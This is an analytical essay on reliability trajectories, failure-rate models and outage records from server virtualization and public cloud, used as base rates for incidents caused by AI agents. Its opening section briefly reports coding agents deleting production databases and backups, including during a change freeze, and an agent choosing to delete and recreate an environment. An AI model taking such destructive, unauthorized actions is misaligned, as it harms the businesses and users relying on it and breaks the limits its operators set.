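# Reliability Trajectories of Past Infrastructure Transitions as Base Rates for Agentic Automation

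## What a reliability trajectory is, and how it becomes a base rate

A technology's reliability trajectory, or maturation curve, is how its failure rate changes from early adoption to routine use. Computing infrastructure has been through several such curves since about 2000, as companies moved their software onto virtual servers, rented cloud machines and containers, and automated much of the configuration. Each change brought new kinds of failure and left records of outages and incidents. A forecaster can use those records to calculate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in past cases, and start from it when judging a new case.

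The new case is the AI agent, a language model that pursues a task over many steps by running commands or calling other software. Agents have begun to delete databases and interrupt services. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped live data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on all changes. At PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses, a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the company's hosting provider. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, the deletion took nine seconds and the disruption lasted over 30 hours, although the data was eventually recovered. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, described the reported loss of the whole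 final cut of a Swedish reality competition. Are these failures normal for a young technology, or are agents failing in ways that the older systems did not?

In December 2025, a cost-management feature of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down. Reuters, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it then opted to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the fault lay in a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. That fairly explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro chose it or how often an engineer with the same permissions would have done so. Estimating that frequency would require data from more than one incident.

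### Counts, rates and availability

An incident is an unplanned event that disrupts or damages a system, whether or not users notice. An outage is an incident that makes all or an essential part of a service unavailable to its users. Sources differ on these definitions. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard vocabulary of the field, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues use "outage" for the period between a failure and the restoration of service, so writers who follow them measure outages in hours, while others count them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes two definitions of a related term, "disruption", and only one of them requires that the system be inoperable for an unacceptable length of time. NIST also counts occurrences that only potentially put a system at risk as security incidents. Two organizations with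 identical systems could therefore report quite different numbers of incidents.

Even a consistent count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which failures occur, such as server-years, changes deployed or agent runs. The failure rate is incidents divided by exposure. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs in their first year and cause 50 incidents, then make 100,000 runs in their second and cause 200. The failure rate has dropped from 5 per thousand runs to 2, although someone reading the news would conclude that the agents were getting worse, because incidents have quadrupled.

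Most public evidence about agents consists of counts of failures, without the number of runs that produced them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents did harm with no attacker involved. If those came from a million runs, the failure rate would be about 0.19 per thousand; if they came from a billion, it would be a thousand times lower. Amazon's internal documents also lack this information. Fortune (2026) reported that early in 2026 those documents at first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone later removed the wording. Amazon has said that only one of the incidents involved AI. Whoever is right about the causes, a trend in incidents could occur whether the failure rate was rising or falling.

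The choice of exposure unit also matters, because an agent run can be a ten-step task or a day's work. If the typical run grows from ten steps to a hundred while the failure rate per run stays flat, the failure rate per step has fallen tenfold.

Infrastructure companies more often publish availability, the share of time a service works. By the figures in AWS's *Availability*, a service that meets a target of 99.9% can be down for 8 hours 45 minutes a year, and one at 99.99% for 52 minutes. Two averages determine the result, the mean time between failures and the mean time to repair:

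availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A system that runs for 150 days (3,600 hours) between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 3,600 / 3,601, or 99.97%. Halving the repair time or doubling the time between failures raises availability to 99.986%. A provider can therefore improve availability by repairing its systems faster, even if they fail as often as before. This matters when an old availability figure has to be used in place of a failure rate that nobody recorded.

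Repair times are a poor guide to trends. Davidovič used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report from Google's reliability engineers, to show that mean time to recovery is poorly suited to making decisions or analyzing trends in production incidents. One very long outage can shift a year's average more than any change in practice does. Availability, meanwhile, doesn't measure data loss. A single 30-hour disruption like the one at PocketOS leaves a service at about 99.66% availability for the year, whether or not the data is ever recovered.

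For some services, AWS suggests calculating availability by dividing successful responses by valid requests, instead of dividing working time by total time. Because this measures availability per request, it is closer to what we need for a comparison with agents.

### How failure rates fall

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find faults through use and fix them. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains that the faults that cause the most failures tend to surface first, so the first repairs reduce the failure rate the most. The remaining faults cause failures less often and take longer to find.

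In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the cumulative failures of aircraft equipment under development against cumulative test time, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to straight lines, and a straight line on such a plot is a power law. A decade later the statistician Larry Crow gave the pattern a probabilistic form, in which failures arrive at random but their expected frequency changes with use. If t is the exposure so far, the expected number of failures is

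N(t) = λt^β

and the failure rate at that moment is the derivative,

λβt^(β−1).

The parameter λ is the number of failures expected by t = 1. The failure rate falls with use when the parameter β is below 1, stays constant when β equals 1, and rises when β is above 1.

Take a system for which t counts thousands of runs, with λ = 10 and β = 0.5.

| Thousands of runs so far (t) | Incidents so far | Current failure rate, per thousand runs | Average rate since the start, per thousand runs |
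|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 25 | 50 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |

Cutting the failure rate tenfold, from 5 to 0.5 per thousand runs, takes a hundredfold increase in cumulative use, from 1,000 to 100,000 runs. Another tenfold cut would take ten million runs.

The last two columns of the table differ by a factor of 1/β, which is two here. Dividing all incidents to date by all use to date overstates the current failure rate of an improving system, because the average includes the early period, when failures were more frequent. NIST's *Duane plots* gives an example in which a 1,500-hour test had eight failures, or one per 187.5 hours on average. The fitted power law puts the time between failures at the end of the test at 333 hours.

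In the model, growth in use can also hide improvement. If β = 0.5 and cumulative use doubles every year, the failure rate falls by 29% a year while the number of new incidents rises by 41% a year.

How steeply the failure rate falls with use depends heavily on β. NIST's rule of thumb, based on improvement tests in many industries, amounts to a β between 0.4 for the best programs and 0.7 for minimally effective ones. (NIST's β is 1 minus the β used here, so it gives the range as 0.3 to 0.6.) A tenfold fall in the failure rate takes about 46 times as much use at a β of 0.4, and more than 2,000 times as much at 0.7. The failure rate falls only while engineers keep making improvements and stays constant once they stop, according to NIST's *NHPP power law*, which sets out the assumptions.

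Some evidence suggests that the decline in failure rate often stops sooner than the power law implies. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones examined 14 sets of failure data, nearly all from US military handbooks. In four sets, the final failure rate was two to five times the initial one. The other ten improved, with final rates averaging 17% of the initial ones, and in most of them a short, steep decline was followed by a long flat stretch. In the worked case, a floor at 17% of the rate at t = 1 would stop the decline at 0.85 failures per thousand runs, after roughly 35,000 runs.

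Jones's percentages are rough. The initial rate in the longest data set, which has 56 failures, comes from a single failure that happened to come early. The flattening in that set is more convincing, because the cumulative failure rate only fell from 0.147 at the seventh failure to 0.135 at the fiftieth. Some of the four data sets without growth may come from tests that only measured the failure rate, with no attempt to lower it. Those sets would not contradict NIST's rule, but the four are still a reason not to assume that every new system gets better.

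All these curves assume a single system under repair, whose use stays comparable throughout. The National Research Council panel gives the example of a system that engineers test first in the cold, fixing what breaks, and then in the heat. Its failure rate may rise in the second test even though it has fewer faults. Adding new functions can also raise the failure rate.

The assumption is even weaker for software. A disk drive stays the same throughout its three to five years of life. *Distributed system availability*, an AWS paper, estimates that Amazon might deploy more than 450 to 750 million software changes over the same period. Each release can add defects, and the causes of past failures may never recur. With AI agents, developers also replace the entire underlying model every few months.

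A failure rate can also fall without any improvement in the system. ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a manual for reliability engineers, reserves the term "reliability growth" for permanent improvements to a design or its manufacture. If the weakest units drop out, the failure rate among the remaining units falls even though the design hasn't changed. Similarly, a cloud service or an agent platform could have fewer failures because its most careless customers left after a disaster.

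For these reasons, a reliability curve is less well defined for a whole technology than for one machine. For example, the failure rate of "the public cloud" between 2006 and 2017 reflected repairs at several providers, better habits among customers, new services, and new customers who had not yet learned those habits. A fitted β can summarize such a path but cannot guarantee that it will continue. The National Research Council panel does not support using growth models for forecasts without thorough validation, and it expects that validation would regularly show them failing beyond the very near future.

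### From past curves to a forecast

People planning a test program know very little about the system they are about to build, so the same panel also suggested that they choose β based on the reliability growth of similar systems that have already been tested and used. Forecasters outside engineering call this taking the outside view.

The terms "inside view" and "outside view" come from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the plan and likely obstacles of the case at hand. One who takes the outside view asks how similar cases turned out. In their example, Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum, which the team expected to take 18 to 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, one member said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. That member's own forecast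 had been as short as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a reference class of similar past cases, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new case in that distribution, moving away from the middle only where evidence supports it. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes an early use on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated that the line would cost about £320 million, including contingency. The overruns of past rail projects implied that planners needed about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget.

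The candidate reference class for agents is the set of earlier changes in how organizations run computers, four of which are considered here. Server virtualization lets one physical server act as several virtual machines, so a single hardware fault can take down many of them. With the public cloud, organizations rent machines and services from a provider and manage them through its control plane, the software that creates, changes and deletes resources. As a result, unrelated customers can have outages at the same time. Configuration-as-code means describing servers, networks and settings in version-controlled files that software applies automatically, which spreads a correct setting or a typing error across a fleet in minutes. Containers package a program with the files it depends on, and a system such as Kubernetes assigns them to machines and restarts any that stop.

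In each of these, people write the instructions and software carries them out. In agentic automation, AI agents change or operate real systems with little step-by-step human direction, so they also write some of the instructions. An engineer states a goal, and the agent works out the commands, reading the result of each before issuing the next.

Whether agents belong in the class of past infrastructure transitions is partly a matter of choice, because one case belongs to many classes. The philosopher John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that any event has countless properties, each of which defines a different class with its own frequency. An agent with access to a production database is a new piece of infrastructure. It is also a program that changes other programs, and in some respects it resembles a new employee who has been given too much access. Each description is accurate,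 but the base rates for these classes may differ. Hans Reichenbach, a later philosopher, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The narrowest class here is agents themselves, but their records go back barely two years, so a forecaster has to rely on less similar cases with longer records.

The range of β above shows how much the choice matters. After a hundredfold increase in use, a system at β = 0.4 has about 6% of its original failure rate, and one at β = 0.7 has about 25%. A system in Jones's no-growth group would have a higher failure rate than it started with.

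The four transitions have two further weaknesses as a reference class. They are not independent, since containers commonly run on virtual machines in the public cloud and configuration-as-code manages all three. They were also all chosen after they had succeeded and become routine. A technology that users abandoned because it stayed unreliable belongs in the class just as much, but far fewer people will have kept its incident records.

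## Server virtualization and the records that preceded it, 1985 to 2014

Detailed failure records for commercial computers go back further than any of the four transitions. In the 1980s Tandem Computers sold machines to organizations that needed them to run without interruption. Each critical part had a duplicate that took over within seconds if the first one stopped. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analyzed the failures that Tandem's customers reported over seven months.

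The sample covered more than 2,000 systems and over 1,300 system-years of use, so failure rates can be calculated from it. Customers reported 166 failures, or one per system every 7.8 years. After interviewing some of them, Gray estimated that they reported only about half of all failures, which would shorten the interval to about four years. Conventional machines of the period failed every week or two.

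About a third of the reported failures came from new hardware or software with recurring problems, which Gray called "infant mortality". Without those, and without failures of disks that had no duplicate, 107 failures remained and the average interval rose to over 11 years. New products therefore accounted for up to a third of the failure rate, in a fleet that was otherwise running well. Gray traced the other 107 failures to these causes (the rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100%):

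| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between such failures, per system |
|---|---|---|
| Administration (maintenance, operation, configuration) | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Environment (power, communications, buildings) | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | not given |

Gray calculated that about 50,000 hardware faults occurred in the sample, but fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Duplicate modules gave less protection against a technician who unplugged the working module while repairing the other.

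The table probably understates the role of people. Gray believed that customers reported almost all the failures that Tandem caused and 75% of those from hardware, but only about 30% of those from their own application software. If half of all failures went unreported, most of the missing ones must have come from administration and the environment. Those two causes would make up about 70% of actual failures, compared with 56% of reported ones.

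Maintenance caused 25% of the failures in the table, which is a reason to leave a working system alone. However, many outages in another Tandem study came from known bugs whose fixes customers had not yet installed. Reliability growth therefore depended on customers installing fixes as well as on Tandem's engineers writing them.

Five years later, Gray (1990), in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, found that software caused 62% of reported outages and system operations 15%. Hardware and its maintenance were no longer major causes. Software's share could have risen from 25% to 62% without software becoming less reliable. If software failures had continued at their 1985 rate, this would have required failures from all other causes to fall by about 80%, cutting the overall failure rate by 60%. Gray similarly explained that software necessarily became the dominant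 cause as the other components improved. Customers still under-reported operators' mistakes, but operations would overtake software only if customers reported fewer than about one in four of the outages those mistakes caused.

### Operator error in internet services

By the early 2000s, large websites relied on many ordinary servers, rather than a few special ones, for reliability. *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examined three services under pseudonyms. Online was a mature portal, Content was a "bleeding-edge" hosting service, and ReadMostly was a mature service whose users mainly read data. The researchers had to read the operators' written accounts one by one because the database fields for cause, duration and customer impact often contradicted those accounts.

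At Online, 296 component failures over seven months led to 40 service failures, meaning failures that could affect users. At Content, 205 component failures led to 56 service failures in three months. ReadMostly had 21 service failures in six months. Content therefore had about 19 service failures a month, compared with about six at Online and between three and four at ReadMostly. These rates are weak evidence that newer services fail more often, because the three services differed in size and design, and ReadMostly supplied reports only for major failures.

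Operator error was the largest cause of service failures at Online and Content. In all three services, more than half of the operator errors that led to service failures were configuration mistakes, and most arose during routine changes such as replacing hardware or upgrading software. Hardware and software components failed more often than operators did, but redundancy usually hid those failures from users. Redundancy was much less effective against operator errors, because operators tend to work on files that affect all or much of a service. Operator errors also often took much longer to repair.

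At ReadMostly, network problems caused 76% of service failures. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought other failures were rare there because the service had simpler and better-tested software, fewer daily changes and more redundant servers. They also examined 40 of Online's failures and found that more testing of the live system would have prevented or reduced 26 of them, while more redundancy would have helped with only nine.

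During the study, one of the services lost its entire problem-tracking database. A configuration problem had kept the tape backup from running for a year and a half, and the staff treated it as a low priority because a second machine held a copy. Then the disk with the original failed. That same evening an operator, unaware of the failure, reinstalled the second machine and erased the only remaining copy. This loss took three separate faults, whereas at PocketOS a single call deleted the database and its backups.

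### What a hypervisor changes

A hypervisor is a layer of software that divides the processor, memory and storage of one physical server, the host, among several virtual machines, each running its own operating system. When a virtual machine's disk is a file on shared storage, another host can start the machine if the first host breaks. Many hypervisors can also move a running virtual machine by copying its memory to another host over the network, so administrators can empty a server before they repair it.

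Suppose a company runs 100 applications, each on its own server, and each server fails once every four years. The company has 25 server failures a year, and each stops one application. It then moves the applications onto ten hosts that fail at the same rate. It now has 2.5 host failures a year, but each stops ten applications. The number of incidents has fallen by 90%, although each application still loses its server once every four years.

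Virtualization reduces downtime in this example by speeding up recovery. If replacing a server takes a day and restarting a virtual machine on another host takes ten minutes, each application's expected downtime from server failures falls from six hours a year to two and a half minutes. This assumes that the other hosts are working and have spare capacity, and it ignores hypervisor failures.

Those omissions matter because consolidation increases the blast radius, the damage one fault can do. Cerveira, Barbosa and Madeira note in *Mitigating Virtualization Failures Through Migration to a Co-Located Hypervisor* that cloud providers run up to hundreds of virtual machines on a single server, sometimes for different customers. Duplicates may also be less independent than they appear, because a failure of the virtualization layer often brings down several virtual machines together (Le, Hsu and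 Tamir, *Resilient Virtual Clusters*, 2011). A service with three copies can survive the loss of any one, but if all three run on the same host, a single failure there can take down the whole service.

### The ESX failure of August 12, 2008

Separate hosts can also fail together if they run the same hypervisor. On August 12, 2008, customers who had installed Update 2 of VMware's ESX 3.5 hypervisor found that they could no longer start virtual machines. According to VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008), the company had mistakenly left a "build timeout" enabled in the released version. This code made the software expire on a set date.

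The timeout had no visible effect until a host's clock reached August 12. From then on, virtual machines would not start, and the hypervisor logged that the product had expired. Moving a running machine to another host also failed.

Virtual machines that were already running probably kept running. Ferguson (2008), in *VMware Releases New ESX and ESXi 3.5 Update*, wrote that they shut down at midnight, but VMware reported only that machines failed to start or move, and its log message suggests that the licence was checked at power-on. A Canadian government alert, reproduced in AusCERT's *VMware ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 patch causing error* (2008), lists the same two symptoms but repeats much of VMware's wording, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

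If virtual machines that were already running did stay up, some companies may not have noticed the problem at first, even though they had lost their protection against other failures. If a host had crashed, no other host with the same update could have restarted its virtual machines. An administrator who shut down a virtual machine for routine maintenance could not have restarted it.

VMware withdrew the download and suggested setting the hosts' clocks to an earlier date as a workaround. It warned that this could break databases, mail servers and other time-sensitive systems that took their time from the host. According to Ferguson, the company issued a temporary patch on August 13 and a corrected release on August 14. VMware acknowledged a gap in its regression testing, which checks that a new version has not broken something that used to work.

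Ordinary use before August 12 could not have exposed this fault. A plot of failures against exposure would have shown no expiry failures until that date, then a jump across every affected host. The power law from reliability growth describes faults that surface gradually, so it would not have predicted the jump. Adding hosts would have helped only if they ran a different version. AI agents built on the same model share a component in the same way. The incident also cannot be converted into a failure rate, because it was unclear how many customers had installed the update.

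### Isolation tests and field data

Researchers have tested how well hypervisors contain faults by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. Cerveira (2021), in *Evaluating and Improving Cloud Computing Dependability*, introduced errors such as flipped bits while virtual machines handled web requests or ran a database benchmark. The errors went into ordinary virtual machines, the hypervisor, or the privileged virtual machine that helps manage the others.

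Faults in an ordinary virtual machine mostly stopped the applications inside it and did not spread to other machines or the hypervisor. Faults in the hypervisor or the privileged machine could make several customers' machines fail together, and some silently corrupted data. Silent corruption is especially hard to find in the records because a service can remain available while returning wrong results.

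Xu and Huang also found a weakness in the shared layer when they injected simulated hardware errors into a hypervisor. Virtualization keeps a software failure in one virtual machine from affecting the others, but a hardware error that reaches the hypervisor can affect several. Some of the damage may be recoverable, since a prototype built by Cerveira moved virtual machines from a failed hypervisor to a second one on the same server and often rescued at least some of them.

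These experiments measure what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur in normal use. If half of all hypervisor faults bring down several machines, a host with one hypervisor fault every ten years will average one multi-machine failure every 20 years, while a host with one fault a year will average one every two years.

Measuring how often machines actually fail requires records from working data centers. In *Failure Analysis of Virtual and Physical Machines*, Birke, Giurgiu and colleagues (2014) studied about 10,000 machines in five commercial data centers over one year. They compared physical and virtual machines by failure rate, time between failures and repair time, and checked whether failures clustered in time or place. They also examined how failures related to each machine's capacity and workload, and how consolidation and frequent switching on and off affected the virtual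 machines.

A year of observation on that scale provides up to 10,000 machine-years of exposure, enough to compare physical and virtual machines in the same period. But companies choose what to virtualize. If they keep their oldest or most demanding applications on physical servers, a difference in failure rates may reflect the applications rather than the hypervisor.

One year of data from an established technology gives only one point on its maturation curve, which is a larger problem for a forecaster. If virtual machines had 0.1 failures per machine-year after their cumulative use had grown a hundredfold, the early rate under NIST's rule of thumb for β could have been about 0.4 to 1.6. Narrowing that range would require comparable measurements from the years when companies first adopted hypervisors. Gray's two Tandem studies span five years, but they followed specialized fault-tolerant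 computers, and the failure rates of virtual machines can't be calculated from changes in the shares of different causes.

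## Public cloud, 2006 to 2017

In 2006 Amazon began renting out virtual machines and storage over the internet, and Microsoft, Google and others followed. Customers no longer had to buy servers, but they now shared a provider's hardware and control plane. Failures also became harder to hide than they had been in a company's own server room, because a provider's outage could affect thousands of customers at once, and some of them complained in public.

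Researchers counted cloud outages from news reports. *How Reliable is Cloudsourcing?* (Clarke, 2011) found 49 outages at 20 providers between 2005 and September 2011. *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2013) found 112 at five providers in reports from 2007 to 2012. The Cloud Security Alliance's *White Paper Analysing Cloud Vulnerability Incidents from 2008-2012* (2013) found 172 incidents, including data leaks as well as outages, in 11,491 news articles. The totals differ at least partly because the teams searched different outlets and defined "cloud" and "outage" differently.

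*Cloud Incident Data* (2013), an analysis of a public database called Cloutage, found that the number of outages was growing exponentially. Cloud use was also growing quickly, so the failure rate may still have fallen. Clarke thought 49 outages was not a large number for so many providers and suggested that companies compare it with the record of their own servers, though few companies published such records.

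### How researchers counted 597 outages

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) assembled a much larger collection. For each of 32 popular services, they searched the web for the service's name, the word "outage" and each month from January 2009 to December 2015. They read the first 30 results of each of these 2,688 searches and collected 1,247 news reports and post-mortems (the accounts that companies publish after a failure), which described 597 unplanned outages. At least four of the researchers reviewed each outage and recorded its duration, causes, effects and repair where the reports gave them.

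Only six of the 32 services rent out computing infrastructure or platforms, among them Amazon's EC2 (virtual machines) and Microsoft Azure. The rest include Gmail, Facebook, Netflix and Xbox Live, so the study is more about large internet services in the cloud era than about cloud providers.

An outage entered the data only if it affected an essential function, reached all or many users, and was publicly reported. Popular services get more coverage, so they appear to fail more often, as do services that are open about their outages. One social network averaged 23 outages a year, mostly because the company announced them itself. Over seven years that is about 160 outages, more than a quarter of the data. Gunawi and colleagues therefore concealed the services' names in their results and warned readers not to rank the services.

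The reports also left a lot out. For 355 of the 597 outages (59%) they gave no cause, and for 31% no duration.

For *Observed Availability of Cloud Services* (2016), Paavolainen used software to collect every message from AWS's public status page for a year from June 2013. The messages described 139 incidents, which lasted 130 minutes on average. An earlier study by Naldi, which relied on media and customer reports, found only 21 Amazon outages, averaging 474 minutes. The two studies cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that journalists report the long outages and miss many shorter ones. Amazon's page was also incomplete, because the company reported only failures above some undisclosed threshold.

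### Availability

In an average year, 25 of the 32 services (78%) missed 99.9% availability, which allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and two missed 99%, which allows 88 hours. In their worst years, 27 services missed 99.9% and ten (31%) missed 99%.

Gunawi and colleagues treat these results as minimums, since outages that were unreported or had no stated duration add nothing to the total. But the total can also overstate downtime, because a five-hour outage that stops a tenth of users from logging in adds as much as one that stops everybody. Li and colleagues give an example from Gmail in 2008. Adding up the worst case for each outage gives 71.5 hours of downtime, or 99.18% availability, but the average user lost only 10 to 15 minutes a month, or about 99.97% availability.

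This probably explains much of the gap between Gunawi and colleagues' results and Paavolainen's figure of 99.983% for the overall availability of AWS. Paavolainen separately counted each of Amazon's 23 availability zones (groups of data centers meant to fail independently). Suppose a service that runs in all 23 has a ten-hour outage in one of them and no other failure that year. Its availability is 99.89%, below the 99.9% target, if we count every hour in which some customers had a problem, but 99.995% if we average over the zones. Averaging is better for a comparison with AI agents, because an agent that deletes a database usually harms one customer rather than all of them.

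Amazon rarely stated how many customers an incident affected, so Paavolainen assumed that it affected everyone who used the service in the affected zone or region. Average reliability across customers was probably better than Paavolainen's estimate.

Gunawi and colleagues classed 59% of the effects recorded in the news reports as full outages and only 2% as data loss. Clarke's smaller survey had found data loss in at least four of 26 incidents at online software providers. The results may differ because the surveys covered different services, or because data loss was more newsworthy when the cloud was new.

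### Causes

Gunawi and colleagues recorded 340 causes for the 242 outages with an explanation, because one outage could have several. In 2014, for example, an Azure operator mistakenly applied a configuration change across the entire infrastructure during an upgrade, and this exposed bugs in the storage servers. That outage counts under upgrades, configuration, human error and bugs. The published percentages are shares of the 340 causes, so they understate how often each one played a part:

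| Cause | Outages | Share of all recorded causes | Share of outages with a known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 54 | 16% | 22% |
| Network | 52 | 15% | 21% |
| Bugs | 51 | 15% | 21% |
| Configuration | 34 | 10% | 14% |
| Traffic load | 31 | 9% | 13% |
| Failure of another service | 28 | 8% | 12% |
| Power | 21 | 6% | 9% |
| Human error | 14 | 4% | 6% |

The remaining causes, such as storage failures and attacks, each had fewer than 20 outages.

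Human error appears to have caused a surprisingly small share of the outages that Gunawi and colleagues studied. Oppenheimer and colleagues had found that operators were the largest cause of failure at two of three earlier internet services. Some of the drop may be real, since providers had automated many routine tasks. But Oppenheimer and colleagues could read internal accounts, whereas Gunawi and colleagues recorded human error only when a public report stated it. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", they classified the outage under configuration, even if someone had typed the wrong setting.

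Automation also introduced errors. At Dropbox in January 2014, an engineer's faulty upgrade script reinstalled the operating system on live machines that held active data, though no engineer had chosen those machines. Gunawi and colleagues concluded that automation had reduced human error partly by moving errors into the automated process.

They also looked for causes that providers had eliminated, and found that every cause could recur in almost any year. The data for 2015, the last year covered, fit this finding less well. Power, storage, servers, other hardware, natural disasters and attacks together account for 76 of the causes recorded from 2009 to 2014, nearly 13 a year, but none in 2015. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. Providers may have become better at surviving physical failures, as Tandem did in the 1980s. But companies also explained less in 2015, when the researchers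 could record only 26 causes of any kind, compared with 58 the year before. With no data for 2016, we can't tell whether the drop lasted.

### Did older services fail less often?

Gunawi and colleagues sorted the outages by year and by the age of the service. They found relatively few outages at young services and plenty at old ones, and concluded that outages can happen at any level of maturity. If internet services followed the power law of reliability growth with a β below 1, we might instead expect older services to have fewer outages. One specialist, who blogged about the study in *Paper Review*, had predicted more outages at young services and attributed the result to services adding users and features as they age.

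That explanation is plausible, but the table of outages by age can't show whether failure rates fell. Each cell gives the total outages in a given year for all services of a given age, but not the number of services or how much people used them. Suppose a service has three outages in its third year and six in its eighth, while its traffic grows from 100 million requests a day to two billion and its engineers go from making 1,000 software changes a year to 1,500. The table would show only that outages doubled, not that outages per request fell by 90% or that outages per change rose by a third.

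Press coverage further distorts the comparison, because a service usually becomes better known as it ages, so more of its outages reach the news. The researchers suggest this as a reason for the low numbers at young services. The choice of services also affects the comparison, because the young ones had already become popular, and some, such as Google Drive and Apple's iCloud, belonged to companies with long experience of running large systems.

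The cells of the table add up to 576 outages, 21 fewer than the study's total, so yearly totals calculated from it would be unreliable. A single cell, for services of one age in 2009, also contains 60 outages, a tenth of the collection.

The study supports a rough base rate per service. If all 32 services had run for the full seven years, the 597 outages would come to 2.7 per service-year, or about 2.0 without the social network that announced so many of its own. Some services launched after 2009, so the true figures are slightly higher. A forecaster could reasonably start from two or three publicly reported outages a year for a large internet service, but this average doesn't show whether the rate was rising or falling.

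Even a rough measure of exposure, such as the number of daily users, helps in interpreting failure counts. In October 2022 Twitter's new owner took the company private, and up to 75% of the staff then lost their jobs. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis et al., 2025) found that user-reported failures dropped from 23 in the year before to 13 in the year after. A loss of users could have explained the drop, but estimates of daily users fell by much less, so failures per user seem to have declined too. Nobody has made this adjustment for the 32 services in the older study, and Talluri and colleagues point out that cloud services still have no standard evaluation of reliability.

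### The Amazon storage outage of April 2011

All the large providers kept spare servers, networks and copies of data, but they still had outages. Gunawi and colleagues found that a backup prevents an outage only if software detects the failure, the failover code switches to the backup, and the backup works. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 3% of failures will still cause outages.

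In an April 2011 outage at Amazon, all three steps went wrong together. The outage began in the Elastic Block Store (EBS), which provides virtual disks, called volumes, to customers' virtual machines. EBS keeps copies of each volume on several storage servers in one availability zone. When a server loses contact with the server that holds its second copy, its software treats that server as failed and looks for free space elsewhere to make a new copy, a process Amazon calls re-mirroring. Finding space normally takes milliseconds, and the volume can't be read or written until the system has selected the main copy.

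According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), engineers were increasing the capacity of the main storage network in one zone in the eastern United States at 12:47 a.m. Pacific time on April 21. They needed to move traffic to another router on the same network but mistakenly sent it to a backup network that was far too small to carry it. Many storage servers lost both networks at once and could no longer reach each other.

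When the engineers reversed the change, many servers reconnected but had lost track of the second copies of their data, and all of them began searching for free space to make new ones. The space soon ran out, and the servers kept searching in a loop, which Amazon called a "re-mirroring storm". About 13% of the zone's volumes were stuck, so the virtual machines that used them stopped as well.

The storm then reached the control plane, which served the whole region. Requests to create volumes in the damaged zone were slow to time out, and they eventually occupied all the threads that process requests, including those needed for other zones. As a result, customers in healthy zones had trouble creating or changing volumes. The heavy traffic also triggered a rare bug that crashed storage servers, and each crash added to the storm by leaving more volumes in need of new copies.

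At 11:30 a.m. engineers found a way to stop the pointless searching, and the damage stopped spreading. Repair took much longer. Amazon didn't want to reuse the failed servers before recovering their data, so staff had to physically move spare machines from elsewhere in the region. By the middle of the next day they had restored all but 2.2% of the zone's volumes, although some of these remained unusable until the control plane could reach them. Amazon could not restore 0.07% of the zone's volumes to a consistent state.

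Customers of Amazon's database service did worse than the 13% suggests. At the peak, 45% of databases that ran only in the damaged zone were stuck, because each database spread its data over several volumes for speed and stopped if any one of them did. If volumes had failed independently, an average of four to five per database would be enough to produce that figure.

Some customers had paid for a second copy of their database in another zone. For 2.5% of such databases in the region, the automatic switch failed after the first copy became stuck, and a person had to step in. A network break followed quickly by a stuck disk had triggered a previously unknown bug. But many customers who had spread their applications over several zones noticed little disruption.

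Amazon promised to check its procedures for network changes and automate more of them, keep more storage free, and make servers wait longer between searches and try their old partners first. It also promised to fix the bug that crashed servers, shorten the control plane's timeouts, and move more of the control plane into individual zones so that one zone could not exhaust the resources of the others.

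Eighteen months later, on October 22, 2012, EBS volumes in the same region became stuck again, according to AWS. Gunawi and colleagues trace this outage to a memory leak, a bug that uses up a server's memory, on several storage servers that were trying to contact a dead one. The monitoring system failed to detect the leak. Amazon may well have fixed every fault from 2011, but a different fault caused a similar outage for customers. A forecaster who counted repairs would therefore see reliability growth that the outage record does not show.

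### Recovery storms

Gunawi and colleagues use the term "recovery storm" for cases where the attempt to recover creates more load than the original failure, as happened in 2011. They found the same pattern at other companies. At Facebook in 2010, an automatic correction for configuration errors flooded the databases with queries, and the failed queries led to more queries. Clarke had noticed similar cascades and quoted a commentator who compared them to an auto-immune disease.

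*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) treats these storms as one kind of metastable failure. In a metastable failure, an event overloads a system, and the system's own reaction, most commonly retries, keeps it overloaded after the event ends.

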